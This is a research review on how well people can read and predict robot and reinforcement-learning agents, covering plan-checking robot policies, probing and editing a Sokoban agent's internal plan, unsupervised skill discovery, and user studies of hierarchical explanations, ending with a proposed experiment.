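1. The model writes its next step and generates ten candidate sequences of movements.
2. A simulator predicts how each sequence would end.
3. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, compares images of the result with the written step.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

They compared this system with the same model without the check, and with a flat π0. All three learned from demonstrations of the same tasks. These are the success rates in percent:

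| Test | Flat | Writes a plan | Plan and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85 | 89 | 97 |
| Reworded instructions | 73 | 86 | 95 |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 16 | 38 | 53 |
| New background and camera angle | 28 | 25 | 45 |

Writing a plan helped most with new combinations, such as two items that had never been put in a basket together, but the effect varied widely between tasks. Success rose from 0% to 80% with two mugs and two plates, but fell from 24% to 0% with milk and butter. The plan-writing model also had extra training labels and took about 20 hours to train, compared with 6 for the flat model. It had no advantage when the background and camera angle changed, presumably because a correct plan doesn't help much if the robot can't aim its hand.

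The check lets the written step influence how the robot moves, which it might not otherwise do, because a different sentence would let different movements through. It can't help if all ten candidate movements are bad, and GPT-4o sometimes misjudges whether the gripper is touching an object. Average computing time per step rose from 147 milliseconds with one candidate to 347 with ten, and each GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds in the background. The predictions were unusually good because they came from the same simulator used for testing. A real robot would need a learned model or a digital copy of its surroundings to make them.

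In some models, the written reasoning guides the robot's actions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a wrong instruction lowered the success rate of a model called DeepThinkVLA. Supplying the correct written reasoning alongside the wrong instruction recovered 47.8 percentage points of that loss.

Agreement between text and movement is weaker evidence than an intervention like this. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, point out that a policy can write an explanation consistent with its action without using that explanation to compute the action. They studied a driving model trained first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate paths. A person compared its reasoning before and after the second stage in 200 samples. The path often improved even when the reasoning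 stayed the same or got worse. Better driving was therefore poor evidence that the stated reasons had improved or that the car was using them.

### Training words and movements to agree

In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (April 2026), Wulff, Tavella and colleagues tried to build agreement between language and action into training. Their test data show a robot arm pushing coloured blocks around a table, with human descriptions of each step.

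The high-level policy generates several candidate sentences for the same scene, and the low-level policy produces movements for each. A third network, trained on the human descriptions, scores how well each sentence fits the image and the movements. Further training makes the high-level policy more likely to generate sentences like the best-scoring one and less likely to generate ones like the worst.

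This did not clearly improve the system. The average squared error of the movements was 0.045, compared with 0.046 after ordinary training on human descriptions. The sentences overlapped less with those descriptions (a BLEU score of 0.063, down from 0.111), although a sentence can use different words and still be right. Wulff and colleagues report no task success rates and don't directly measure whether sentences and movements agreed more often afterwards.

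The low-level policy may have been too weak to show whether better sentences help, because it didn't follow even human-written steps. With those steps, the similarity between the direction of its movements and that of the recorded ones was about −0.03, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

The method also changes only the high-level policy, so it could teach the robot to describe its movements more accurately, but it wouldn't teach the low-level policy to follow the description. Xie and colleagues instead changed how the low-level policy uses its target. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that written reasoning helps a robot only when the training text is reliable, relevant to the action and well integrated into the policy.

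### Flat policies that ignore the instruction

A flat policy has no plan, but it can still ignore the person's instruction. In October 2026, Jiang, Cao and colleagues tested four robot policies in *Encoded but Not in Control*. None of the policies states a subtask in words before acting, though one, LingBot-VA, predicts future camera images. The researchers kept each scene the same and changed the instruction to name another object that was visible and within reach.

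In the simulator, the four policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in only 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, where two of them were also tested, π0.5 went for the original object 80.8% of the time and GR00T N1.7 did so 94.2% of the time. All four succeed on more than 98% of these simulated tasks with the usual instructions, so an ordinary success rate would not reveal the problem.

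With a random sentence in place of the instruction, π0.5 still completed the original task 65% of the time in the same set of scenes, and 79% on LIBERO-Long. On LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, its success rate fell from 98% to 12%. So the policy does depend on language when the scene alone doesn't determine the task.

In the erasure experiment, Xie and colleagues measured utility on LIBERO-Long, where the scene alone often reveals the task, so a waypoint had little to add. Policies probably ignore instructions and waypoints for similar reasons. If each scene in the training data comes with only one task, a policy can match the demonstrations without using the instruction, and a low-level policy can match them without using its waypoint. The flat Minecraft agent seems to have learned to ignore colour words for the same reason, in rooms with only one block.

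Looking inside a flat policy might not reveal the error. Jiang, Cao and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, on π0.5 and GR00T. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly. In one case, a robot instructed to take the barbecue sauce took the tomato sauce. A display based on such a probe would have shown "barbecue sauce" the whole time. The researchers also found that the instruction contributed relatively little to the movements, but they don't claim to have established the cause of the failure.

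A written subtask would make this kind of mistake easier to notice. If the robot wrote "pick up the tomato sauce", a person could stop it before it moved. If it wrote "pick up the barbecue sauce" but reached for the tomato sauce, the text would be misleading until the robot's movement revealed the mismatch. In either case, the robot might not follow a correction.

Flat policies can learn to follow instructions when the scene doesn't show which task to do. Cai and colleagues tested this at a makeup table by giving a robot instructions that named different objects in matched starting scenes. Without a high-level policy, the robot put away the cotton pad in ten of ten trials, the eyelash curler in nine and the makeup puff in ten. They had trained it on demonstrations of these tasks, so it had presumably seen similar scenes paired with different instructions.

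## A flat Sokoban agent whose plan can be read from its network

The flat robot policies that ignored their instructions still contained information about the requested object, but it hardly affected their movements. A flat agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban contains more useful information, a plan that researchers can display, edit and then watch the agent carry out. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes how Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found it.

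In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Playing well therefore requires looking many moves ahead.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It takes the board as input and outputs a move, without skills, subgoals or a built-in model of the game. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

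The network's memory has three layers. Each layer is an 8 by 8 grid, like the board, with 32 numbers at every position. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times, and each round of updates is called a tick.

### Probing for arrows

To look for a plan in this memory, Bush and colleagues used linear probes. For each possible answer k, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers:

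score_k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of 32 numbers at one position in the memory, and w_k is a list of 32 weights that the probe learns for answer k. The probe gives the answer with the highest score. With five possible answers it has only 160 weights, so it can't work out a Sokoban solution by itself.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might keep track of two things about each square:

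- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

The possible answers to both are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it play 3,000 episodes and labelled the squares afterwards.

A probe that always answered "never" would be right about most squares. They therefore used the F1 score, which for "left" combines the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct with the share of true "left" squares that it finds. A perfect score is 1. For comparison, they trained similar probes on the board itself instead of the memory. These are averages over the five answers, calculated from the published score for each:

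| What the probe sees | Agent's movements | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3 by 3 squares of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| One position in memory, layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| One position in memory, layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| One position in memory, layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

When the probe's predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they tend to form connected paths from boxes to targets. Arrows are sometimes missing or wrong, more often on the agent's path than on the boxes' paths.

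The agent stores its plan as a map rather than a list of coming moves, such as "left, left, up". To test for a list, Bush and colleagues trained probes on a whole memory layer to predict the agent's move up to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes of the board, despite having 64 times as many weights. The map shows where each box will go but not which box will go first, which a hierarchical agent's trace does show.

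### How the plan takes shape

Running the probe after every tick shows the plan as it forms. Paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, and several grow at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard planning method that is efficient because two short searches consider fewer paths than one long search. With three options at each step, a ten-step search has 3^10 = 59,049 paths, while two five-step searches have 486 in total.

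The agent also drops bad plans. In one level, the arrows first lead a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, the arrows change to a longer route that works. When the researchers added a wall in the middle of an episode, the agent found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in only three of the five published examples, perhaps because it treats some routes as finished.

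Those are selected examples, but Bush and colleagues also tested the effect of extra thinking time across 1,000 episodes. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each episode, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes' F1 scores rose over those ticks. The arrows predict what the agent will do, so the rising scores mean that the plan was getting closer to what the agent eventually did.

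They also designed levels with a trap. A box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. With corridors two squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time. With corridors of 14 squares, it needed three steps of standing still to do the same. One would expect this if the agent has to build a path back from the far end before its plan takes account of the entrance.

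The agent began to benefit from thinking time in the same period of training that its arrows became readable. This timing is weaker evidence, since many abilities improve early in training.

### Editing the arrows

The arrows could still be a by-product that the agent never uses. To find out, Bush and colleagues edited them, using the probe's own weights:

new g = g + w_k

Adding the weights for "never" at a position should make the network treat that square as one to avoid, and adding the weights for "right" should put an arrow there.

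They built 200 levels in which the agent can walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and another 200 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, it takes the short one. The researchers added "never" along the short route and one arrow at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent went on to solve the level the long way. These are the success rates in percent, alongside those for edits of similar size with random weights:

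| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can send the agent the other way, but their success varied widely. The real edits worked much more often. In the published examples, the rest of the plan also changed to match the new arrow, which suggests that the agent replans around the edit. The waypoints in Xie and colleagues' unrepaired robot failed a similar test.

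Probes for box pushes are most accurate in layer 2, but edits to the network's representation of those pushes work best in layer 3. The layer where a probe is most accurate is therefore not always the one where the information has the most influence.

Edits can also help the agent. Without thinking time, it solved none of 200 trap levels, but adding an arrow in layer 2 that led into the corridor was highly effective at making it keep the entrance clear.

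### Reading the plan without a probe

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed another network with the same design that they had trained separately. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 hold the plan. One channel, for instance, is active on squares from which the agent will push a box down. A person can read the plan from such channels without training a probe.

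The researchers checked their channel labels by erasing what the channels carried over from the previous step. Doing this to the 59 plan channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely vary along with the plan. Their own figures support this only in part. They tried to make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to take. For box pushes, editing the channels worked 86.3% of the time and editing with a probe 82.5%, so the probe was nearly as good. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%, and there the criticism seems fair. (Both are low partly because the movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.)

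They also worked out how the network builds its plan:

1. Some weights start short paths next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights copy activity in the "right" channel to the next square on the right, and similarly for the other directions, so the paths grow. They go straight on by preference and turn when they have to.
3. Walls produce negative values. These travel back along a path that has hit a dead end and weaken it, so that another path can take over.
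4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

To test step 3, they changed the negative values at a wall to positive ones. The plan then went straight through the wall.

This level of detail can explain why the agent chose a route, which the traces of most hierarchical agents can't. The agent usually takes the shortest path because it tends to choose the first path that connects a box to a target, and short paths usually connect first. An observer would naturally assume that it prefers short paths. Taufeeque and colleagues separated the two explanations by starting the agent with two partly built paths in its memory. One was 13 squares long in total and the other 7, but each needed only two more squares, and the agent took the longer one.

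Their account also helped them fix a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where paths fade before they connect. In a family of zigzag levels, the original agent failed on every board more than 15 squares wide. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the paths by 1.2 let it solve boards up to 25 squares wide.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four more networks they trained from different random starting points. But 21 of the 96 channels in the main network still have no label, and moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan for no apparent reason. They also can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, which would be the easiest thing to see in a hierarchical agent with named skills.

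### Skills inside a model that predicts the next step

The Sokoban agent's plan consists of single moves. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked inside another kind of flat network for longer units of behavior, like options.

In one environment, an agent on a 7 by 7 grid has to step on coloured squares in a set order, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode. In the other, a simulated ant does much the same on a 4 by 4 grid. A subgoal is a pair of colours in the first environment and a single colour in the second.

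The researchers, all at Google, trained models on recordings of expert agents completing short sequences of subgoals. Each model predicted the next action and observation from everything so far, much as a language model predicts the next word. The recordings contained no rewards or subgoal labels, but a model can predict an expert's moves better if it infers where the expert is going.

On the grid, linear probes could partly identify the current subgoal. Their accuracy was about 30% in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onward, compared with 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. No probe could be right all the time, because an expert's first few steps often don't reveal where it is heading.

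Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a small add-on for each subgoal, this time using labels. Halfway through the network, it changes the internal activity e:

new e = e + U e

U is a table of weights specific to that subgoal. When the researchers switched on the right add-ons in the right order, the model had a high success rate on sequences that were longer than those in training and in new orders.

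### Finding the skills without labels

The next step was to do this without labels, using a second network called the metacontroller. It produces a code z of eight numbers, which determines U, and a switch β between 0 and 1:

z_t = β_t × (new code) + (1 − β_t) × z_{t−1}

When β is 0, the old code stays, and when β is 1, the new code replaces it. β therefore serves as an option's termination condition.

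During this stage of training, the metacontroller processes each full recording, including future steps. It is trained to help the first network, which stays frozen, predict the expert's actions, with a penalty on how much information its codes carry. Nothing in the training explicitly rewards rare switching, yet β ended up close to either 0 or 1 and jumped to 1 almost exactly when the expert changed subgoals.

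Freezing was essential. When the two networks trained together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the beginning, so a single skill covered the entire task, as often happens with Option-Critic.

### Where standard fine-tuning failed

For the final test on the grid, the agent had to complete six pairs of colours in order, twice as many as in the recordings. No two neighbouring pairs in the test had followed each other in training. The ant's test had the same design but used four colours instead of three. The only reward was a 1 for completing the whole sequence.

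Kobayashi and colleagues first tried GRPO, a common method for fine-tuning language models. GRPO explores by varying single actions, and the pretrained model had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing the sequence by luck, so GRPO got almost no successes to learn from and failed.

Their own method, internal reinforcement learning, trains a new policy to choose the codes while everything else stays frozen. This policy uses only past information and chooses a new code only when the switch allows. The method reached a high success rate in both environments, while none of the alternatives learned the task within a million episodes. These included CompILE, an older method that also discovers skills from recordings, and the version whose two networks were trained together.

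One failed version, in which the metacontroller chose a new code at every step, helps to explain the result. It also succeeded fairly often at first, so it was exploring well, but it didn't improve. Making fewer choices must therefore have helped the agent learn from its successes as well as find them. Nachum and colleagues had attributed most of their hierarchical ants' advantage to exploration.

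The tasks suit the method because their designers built them out of subgoals, and Kobayashi and colleagues caution that their setup is controlled. They also turn the flat model into a hierarchical policy, so the finished agent is no longer flat. SAW does the reverse, flattening a hierarchical policy.

Like SkillTree's skills, the discovered ones have no names. To test what they do, Kobayashi and colleagues collected codes that were active when the ant reached a particular colour, then switched them on partway through episodes in new layouts. The ant reached that colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. For a move from one colour to another that never occurred in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. The codes clearly influence the ant, but a reader who took one to mean "go to blue" would still have been wrong more often than right. The researchers note that the codes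 came from other layouts and from noisy sampling, so better-chosen ones might work more reliably.

### What each kind of reading costs

The Sokoban probe is tiny and takes little compute to train. The harder part is deciding what to probe for, which required people who understood both the game and the network. The network's memory also has the same layout as the board, which made their work easier. Bush and colleagues don't expect this to hold for many other agents, such as simulated robots with ordinary networks. They did find similar arrows in a Sokoban agent without any memory, though they had to make their edits four times as strong. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

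Researchers can miss a plan if they probe for the wrong concept. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports probes of the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The best probes predicted the model's next action correctly 66% of the time, but predicted all of its next five actions correctly only 7% of the time. That is far better than the 0.1% expected from guessing, but it suggests little planning. The Sokoban agent would have seemed just as short-sighted if Bush and colleagues had probed only for its upcoming moves.

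Even when a probe predicts correctly, researchers still need to test whether the network uses what the probe found. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a probe could predict which animal a language model would mention in the next sentence of a story, but what the probe had found seems to have had no effect on the model's choice. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cites experiments with rhymes in which the effect of an edit depended on the model and on where in the text the researchers made it. A successful test on one network is therefore weak evidence that the same test would succeed on another.

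AI may eventually do some of this work. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) turns the Sokoban findings into a checklist, with items such as whether a plan grows from both boxes and targets. If AI agents could make such findings on their own, checking each new network would take people much less work.

A hierarchy with named skills comes with labels a reader can understand. Swapping one label for another and watching the agent should also be easier than finding a plan in a flat network, since nobody has to guess the concept or train a probe. Yet few studies of hierarchical agents report such a test. A label such as "Get blue" looks convincing even without the kind of evidence needed to show that 32 unlabelled numbers encode a plan.

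Probes could also help interpret hierarchical agents, because their low-level policies are usually flat networks. In the Minecraft agent, a probe of the network that carries out "Find blue" might show the planned route, if that network plans one.

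## Whether people understand hierarchical agents better

Only a test with people can show whether skill labels help them predict what an agent will do. The most direct test would be to show people a hierarchical agent and a flat one, or the same agent with and without its trace, and count their correct predictions. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Shu and colleagues instead offered sample plans as evidence, and Emunds and colleagues counted rules.

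User studies are uncommon in this field. Puiutta and Veith counted them for 5 of 13 methods, and *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later survey found them in 16 of 74 papers. Some indirect evidence does exist, and a little of it compares hierarchical agents with flat ones.

### Playing with both kinds of agent

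*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2025) provides the closest comparison. Participants played Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen and serve as many soups as they can. The hierarchical agent's high-level policy picks one of 12 subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and its low-level policy carries it out. In each of five kitchens, every participant played one 80-second round with this agent and one with a flat agent.

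The two comparisons differed in the partners the agents had trained with. People preferred the hierarchical agent 58% of the time in one, which had 47 participants, and 65% of the time in the other, which had 24. Both groups rated it significantly more understandable, but only the smaller group trusted it significantly more.

Participants rated how understandable the agents were but didn't have to predict their next moves. The hierarchical agents also scored at least 18% higher with human partners, so participants may have rated them as more understandable because they served more soup.

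The participants judged the agents by playing with them, not by reading a trace. If the hierarchy did make the agent easier to understand, that advantage probably came from changes in its behaviour rather than from readable labels. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suggest that a flat agent can pick up odd habits in training, such as holding on to an onion until its partner stands in a particular spot. Their low-level policy is rewarded for completing the subtask, so its training does not encourage this habit.

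People may also like an agent because it is hard to predict. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) had 15 people play a team combat game against three opponents. In the hierarchical one, a language model chose among four learned skills about twice a second. Nine people found this opponent the most human-like, five chose a flat agent, and one chose an agent that followed hand-written rules. The researchers attribute the result partly to "unpredictability". The rule-following agent, which came last, switched between skills in less varied ways and was probably the easiest to predict.

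*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), by Qian, Diaz and colleagues, does not compare hierarchical policies with flat ones. Its "Hier" and "Flat" agents both have two levels and differ only in the design of their rewards. Thirty people watched videos and rated how well the agents followed written preferences, such as delivering all supplies of one type before starting on another. For that preference, 77% of the "Hier" agents behaved perfectly by the researchers' own measure, and 77% got a perfect rating from every participant. For the "Flat" agents, both figures were 12.5%. So people can judge quite well whether an agent follows a written preference by watching it.

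### Liking, trusting and predicting

These studies mostly measured whether people liked or trusted an agent, which is separate from whether they could predict it. Puiutta and Veith describe an experiment by Madumal and colleagues with an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Explaining why the agent took one action rather than another improved people's predictions and satisfaction, but not their trust.

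People can also feel they understand an explanation that tells them very little. Towers and colleagues trained agents to pursue four goals in the game Ms. Pac-Man: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people moments from the game, each with one of four kinds of explanation, and asked which goal the agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

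| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People found a sentence naming the next action almost as clear as the video, but they did little better than chance with it. They were "very confident" in 48 of their answers about such sentences, and only 21% of those answers were right.

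A skill label is also a short phrase in plain words, such as "chase the ghosts". People would probably learn more about a goal from the label than from a single action, because the label covers many steps. But their feeling that they understood it would be poor evidence that they did.

A tidy trace could easily make people like and trust an agent more without helping them predict what it will do. The trace uses familiar words in a sensible order, so a reader can follow it without checking it. The plant-watering agent's labels, for instance, look just as good when the can is empty. A reader who rarely watches the agent has little reason to become suspicious, and each sensible-looking trace may add to their trust. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues warn that their own agent could attract misplaced trust, because neural networks still carry out the readable subtasks.

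Actually understanding an agent may still not help people make a practical decision about it. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) showed people how a game image would have to change for the agent to act differently. This helped them work out the agents' strategies, but it didn't help them choose the right agent for a particular job.

### When more explanation makes prediction worse

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested description and prediction separately. Their agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each decision. It had no skills, but its estimate of future reward was a sum of six parts:

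Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Each part Q_c covers one type of reward c, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or penalties for damaging a friendly one. On-screen bars showed the six parts for each possible attack. Saliency maps, a second kind of explanation, highlighted the features of the scene that most affected each estimate.

The researchers assigned 124 people without training in AI to four groups. One saw the bars, one saw the maps, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the attack, then saw what the agent did along with their group's explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

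Only the group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen the bars did significantly better than those who hadn't, while the maps had a weaker effect. Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a flaw in the agent, which predicted large penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking enemies.

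The predictions were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. At three decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. Some participants tried to consider everything they had seen, while those without explanations used simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", which happened to be right. At another decision, everyone who had only the bars was wrong.

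A trace might avoid this overload because it is short. But the experiment suggests that people who can describe an agent well can't necessarily predict what it will do. For example, someone could accurately describe the Minecraft agent as "finding a block, then picking it up" and still not know which way it will turn.

### Explanations that name a subgoal

The best evidence that naming subgoals helps people comes from a study of people taking advice from a program. In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022), 105 people did a restaurant planning task with help from the program, which sometimes recommended a poor action. Some saw only the recommended action. Others also saw the subgoal it served, or an explanation of how it would make later actions possible.

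People who saw subgoals rejected more of the bad recommendations and did the task better. They also did better after the program stopped giving advice, so they had learned something about the task. In a direct comparison, people strongly preferred the version with subgoals.

This is promising for hierarchical agents, but the adviser was a planning program with an explicit list of actions and the subgoals they achieve. A neural low-level policy has no such list, so its label can be wrong in ways that the planner's can't. Das and colleagues also measured how well people did the task, not how well they could predict an agent's behavior.

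Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama studied explanations at two levels of detail in *Are We On The Same Page?* (2020). Participants imagined being trapped in an office building after an earthquake while a robot explained its route. The hierarchical explanation started with a broad cause, such as a power cut, and added details such as a locked door or a dead elevator only when necessary. Two older methods explained the changes without grouping them this way. The researchers recruited 68 people and used 54 responses.

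People given hierarchical explanations had an accuracy score of 94.4%, against 86.6% and 77.5% for the other groups. The paper describes this score as the match between its algorithm's output and people's responses, so it isn't simply the share of correct predictions. The robot also took 3 random actions out of 36, which attentive participants should have questioned. People with hierarchical explanations questioned 3.2 actions on average, compared with 4.7 and 7.2 in the other groups. That is close to the right number, though they could have questioned the wrong actions. They also reported less mental effort, perhaps because they had about half as many explanations to read. The robot's policy did not differ between the groups, so the study supports the use of hierarchical explanations but doesn't show whether people understand hierarchical agents better.

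Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, combine the two approaches by adding the agent's current subgoal to reward bars like Anderson's. If a robot turns left because the bar for "progress" is higher on that side, an observer who doesn't know the subgoal can't tell what the robot is making progress toward. Rietz and colleagues argue that showing the subgoal makes the agent's future behaviour more predictable. This is plausible, and Anderson's method of asking people for a prediction at every decision would test it well.

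Puiutta and Veith cite a study by van der Waa and colleagues in which people tended to prefer explanations of a policy to explanations of single actions. A trace falls between the two, since it covers a whole episode but not what the agent would do in other situations. The finding is about preference, so it doesn't show which kind of explanation leads to better predictions.

A summary of an agent's behaviour can cover more situations. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* reports two user studies that combined reward bars with video clips of decisive moments. The bars were more useful for identifying an agent's preferences, and the clips helped further when those preferences differed only slightly. With a hierarchical agent, researchers could instead show several clips of each skill, including failures, so that people learn what "Get blue" looks like in practice. Nobody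 seems to have tested summaries organised by skill.

### A study that would settle the question

A good test needs a simulated task with subgoals that a program can check, such as Overcooked or the plant-watering house. It also needs a hierarchical agent and a flat one that succeed equally often, because people may find a more capable agent easier to understand. Researchers could stop training the better agent early to match them. They would then assign people at random to four groups:

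1. Video of the hierarchical agent.
2. The same video with the agent's trace.
3. Video of the flat agent.
4. The flat agent's video with labels that a separate program infers from its behaviour.

Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show whether the trace helps. Comparing groups 1 and 3 would show whether hierarchical behaviour is easier to predict even without labels, as the Overcooked ratings weakly suggest. If group 4 did as well as group 2, people could get the same benefit from labelling a flat agent afterwards.

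The video would pause at intervals, and participants would choose what happens next from four plausible continuations. The label must not give away the answer. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a next-action prediction test rules out explanations that contain the next action. If the trace shows the label "carry the can to the plant", asking where the agent is going tests only whether participants can read the label. Better questions are which way the agent will go around the table, what it will do after reaching the plant, and whether it would still have gone to the tap if the can had been full. The last question tests whether participants know why the agent chose a skill.

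Participants should also be tested on some new situations without a trace, to separate what they have learned about the agent from what they can read from the current label. In *RACCER* (2023), people saw ten situations with explanations and then predicted the agent's actions in ten others without explanations.

Satisfaction and trust need their own measures. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a 70-person study with separate hypotheses for accuracy, satisfaction, trust and mental effort. Researchers could also measure trust through behaviour, by letting participants stop the agent before it makes a mistake and penalising them for stopping it unnecessarily.

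The most important episodes are those in which the label is wrong. These should include episodes where a skill fails, where a skill does something other than its name suggests, and where the low-level policy ignores the label, as Xie and colleagues' unrepaired robot ignored its waypoints. One of the four continuations should match the label and another should show what the agent did, so that the answers show whether people were relying on the label or on the agent's behavior.

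Results for accurate and wrong labels have to be reported separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with a trace are right 80% of the time when the label is accurate and 20% when it is wrong, while people without one are always right 55% of the time. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the overall accuracy with a trace is:

0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p

The trace raises accuracy to 74% when 10% of the labels are wrong, but lowers it to 50% when half are wrong. It makes no difference when about 42% are wrong, so researchers could make the same trace look helpful or harmful by choosing the mix of episodes.

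The study wouldn't have to be huge. Detecting a rise from 55% to 65% takes roughly 376 independent answers per group, for the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect at the 5% significance level. But answers from the same person tend to be alike. If each person answers 20 questions and the correlation between their answers is 0.1, each group needs about 1,090 answers, or 55 people. Comparing accurate and wrong labels separately would take more people.

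A fifth group could be shown how reliable each step is. *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues, 2022) estimates the chance of success for each action in a subtask by dividing the number of times the action was part of a successful attempt by the total number of times the agent took it. A similar count for whole skills could change the label "find blue" to "find blue, succeeds 72% of the time". If the percentage made people watch more carefully, they should do better than group 2 when the label is wrong.
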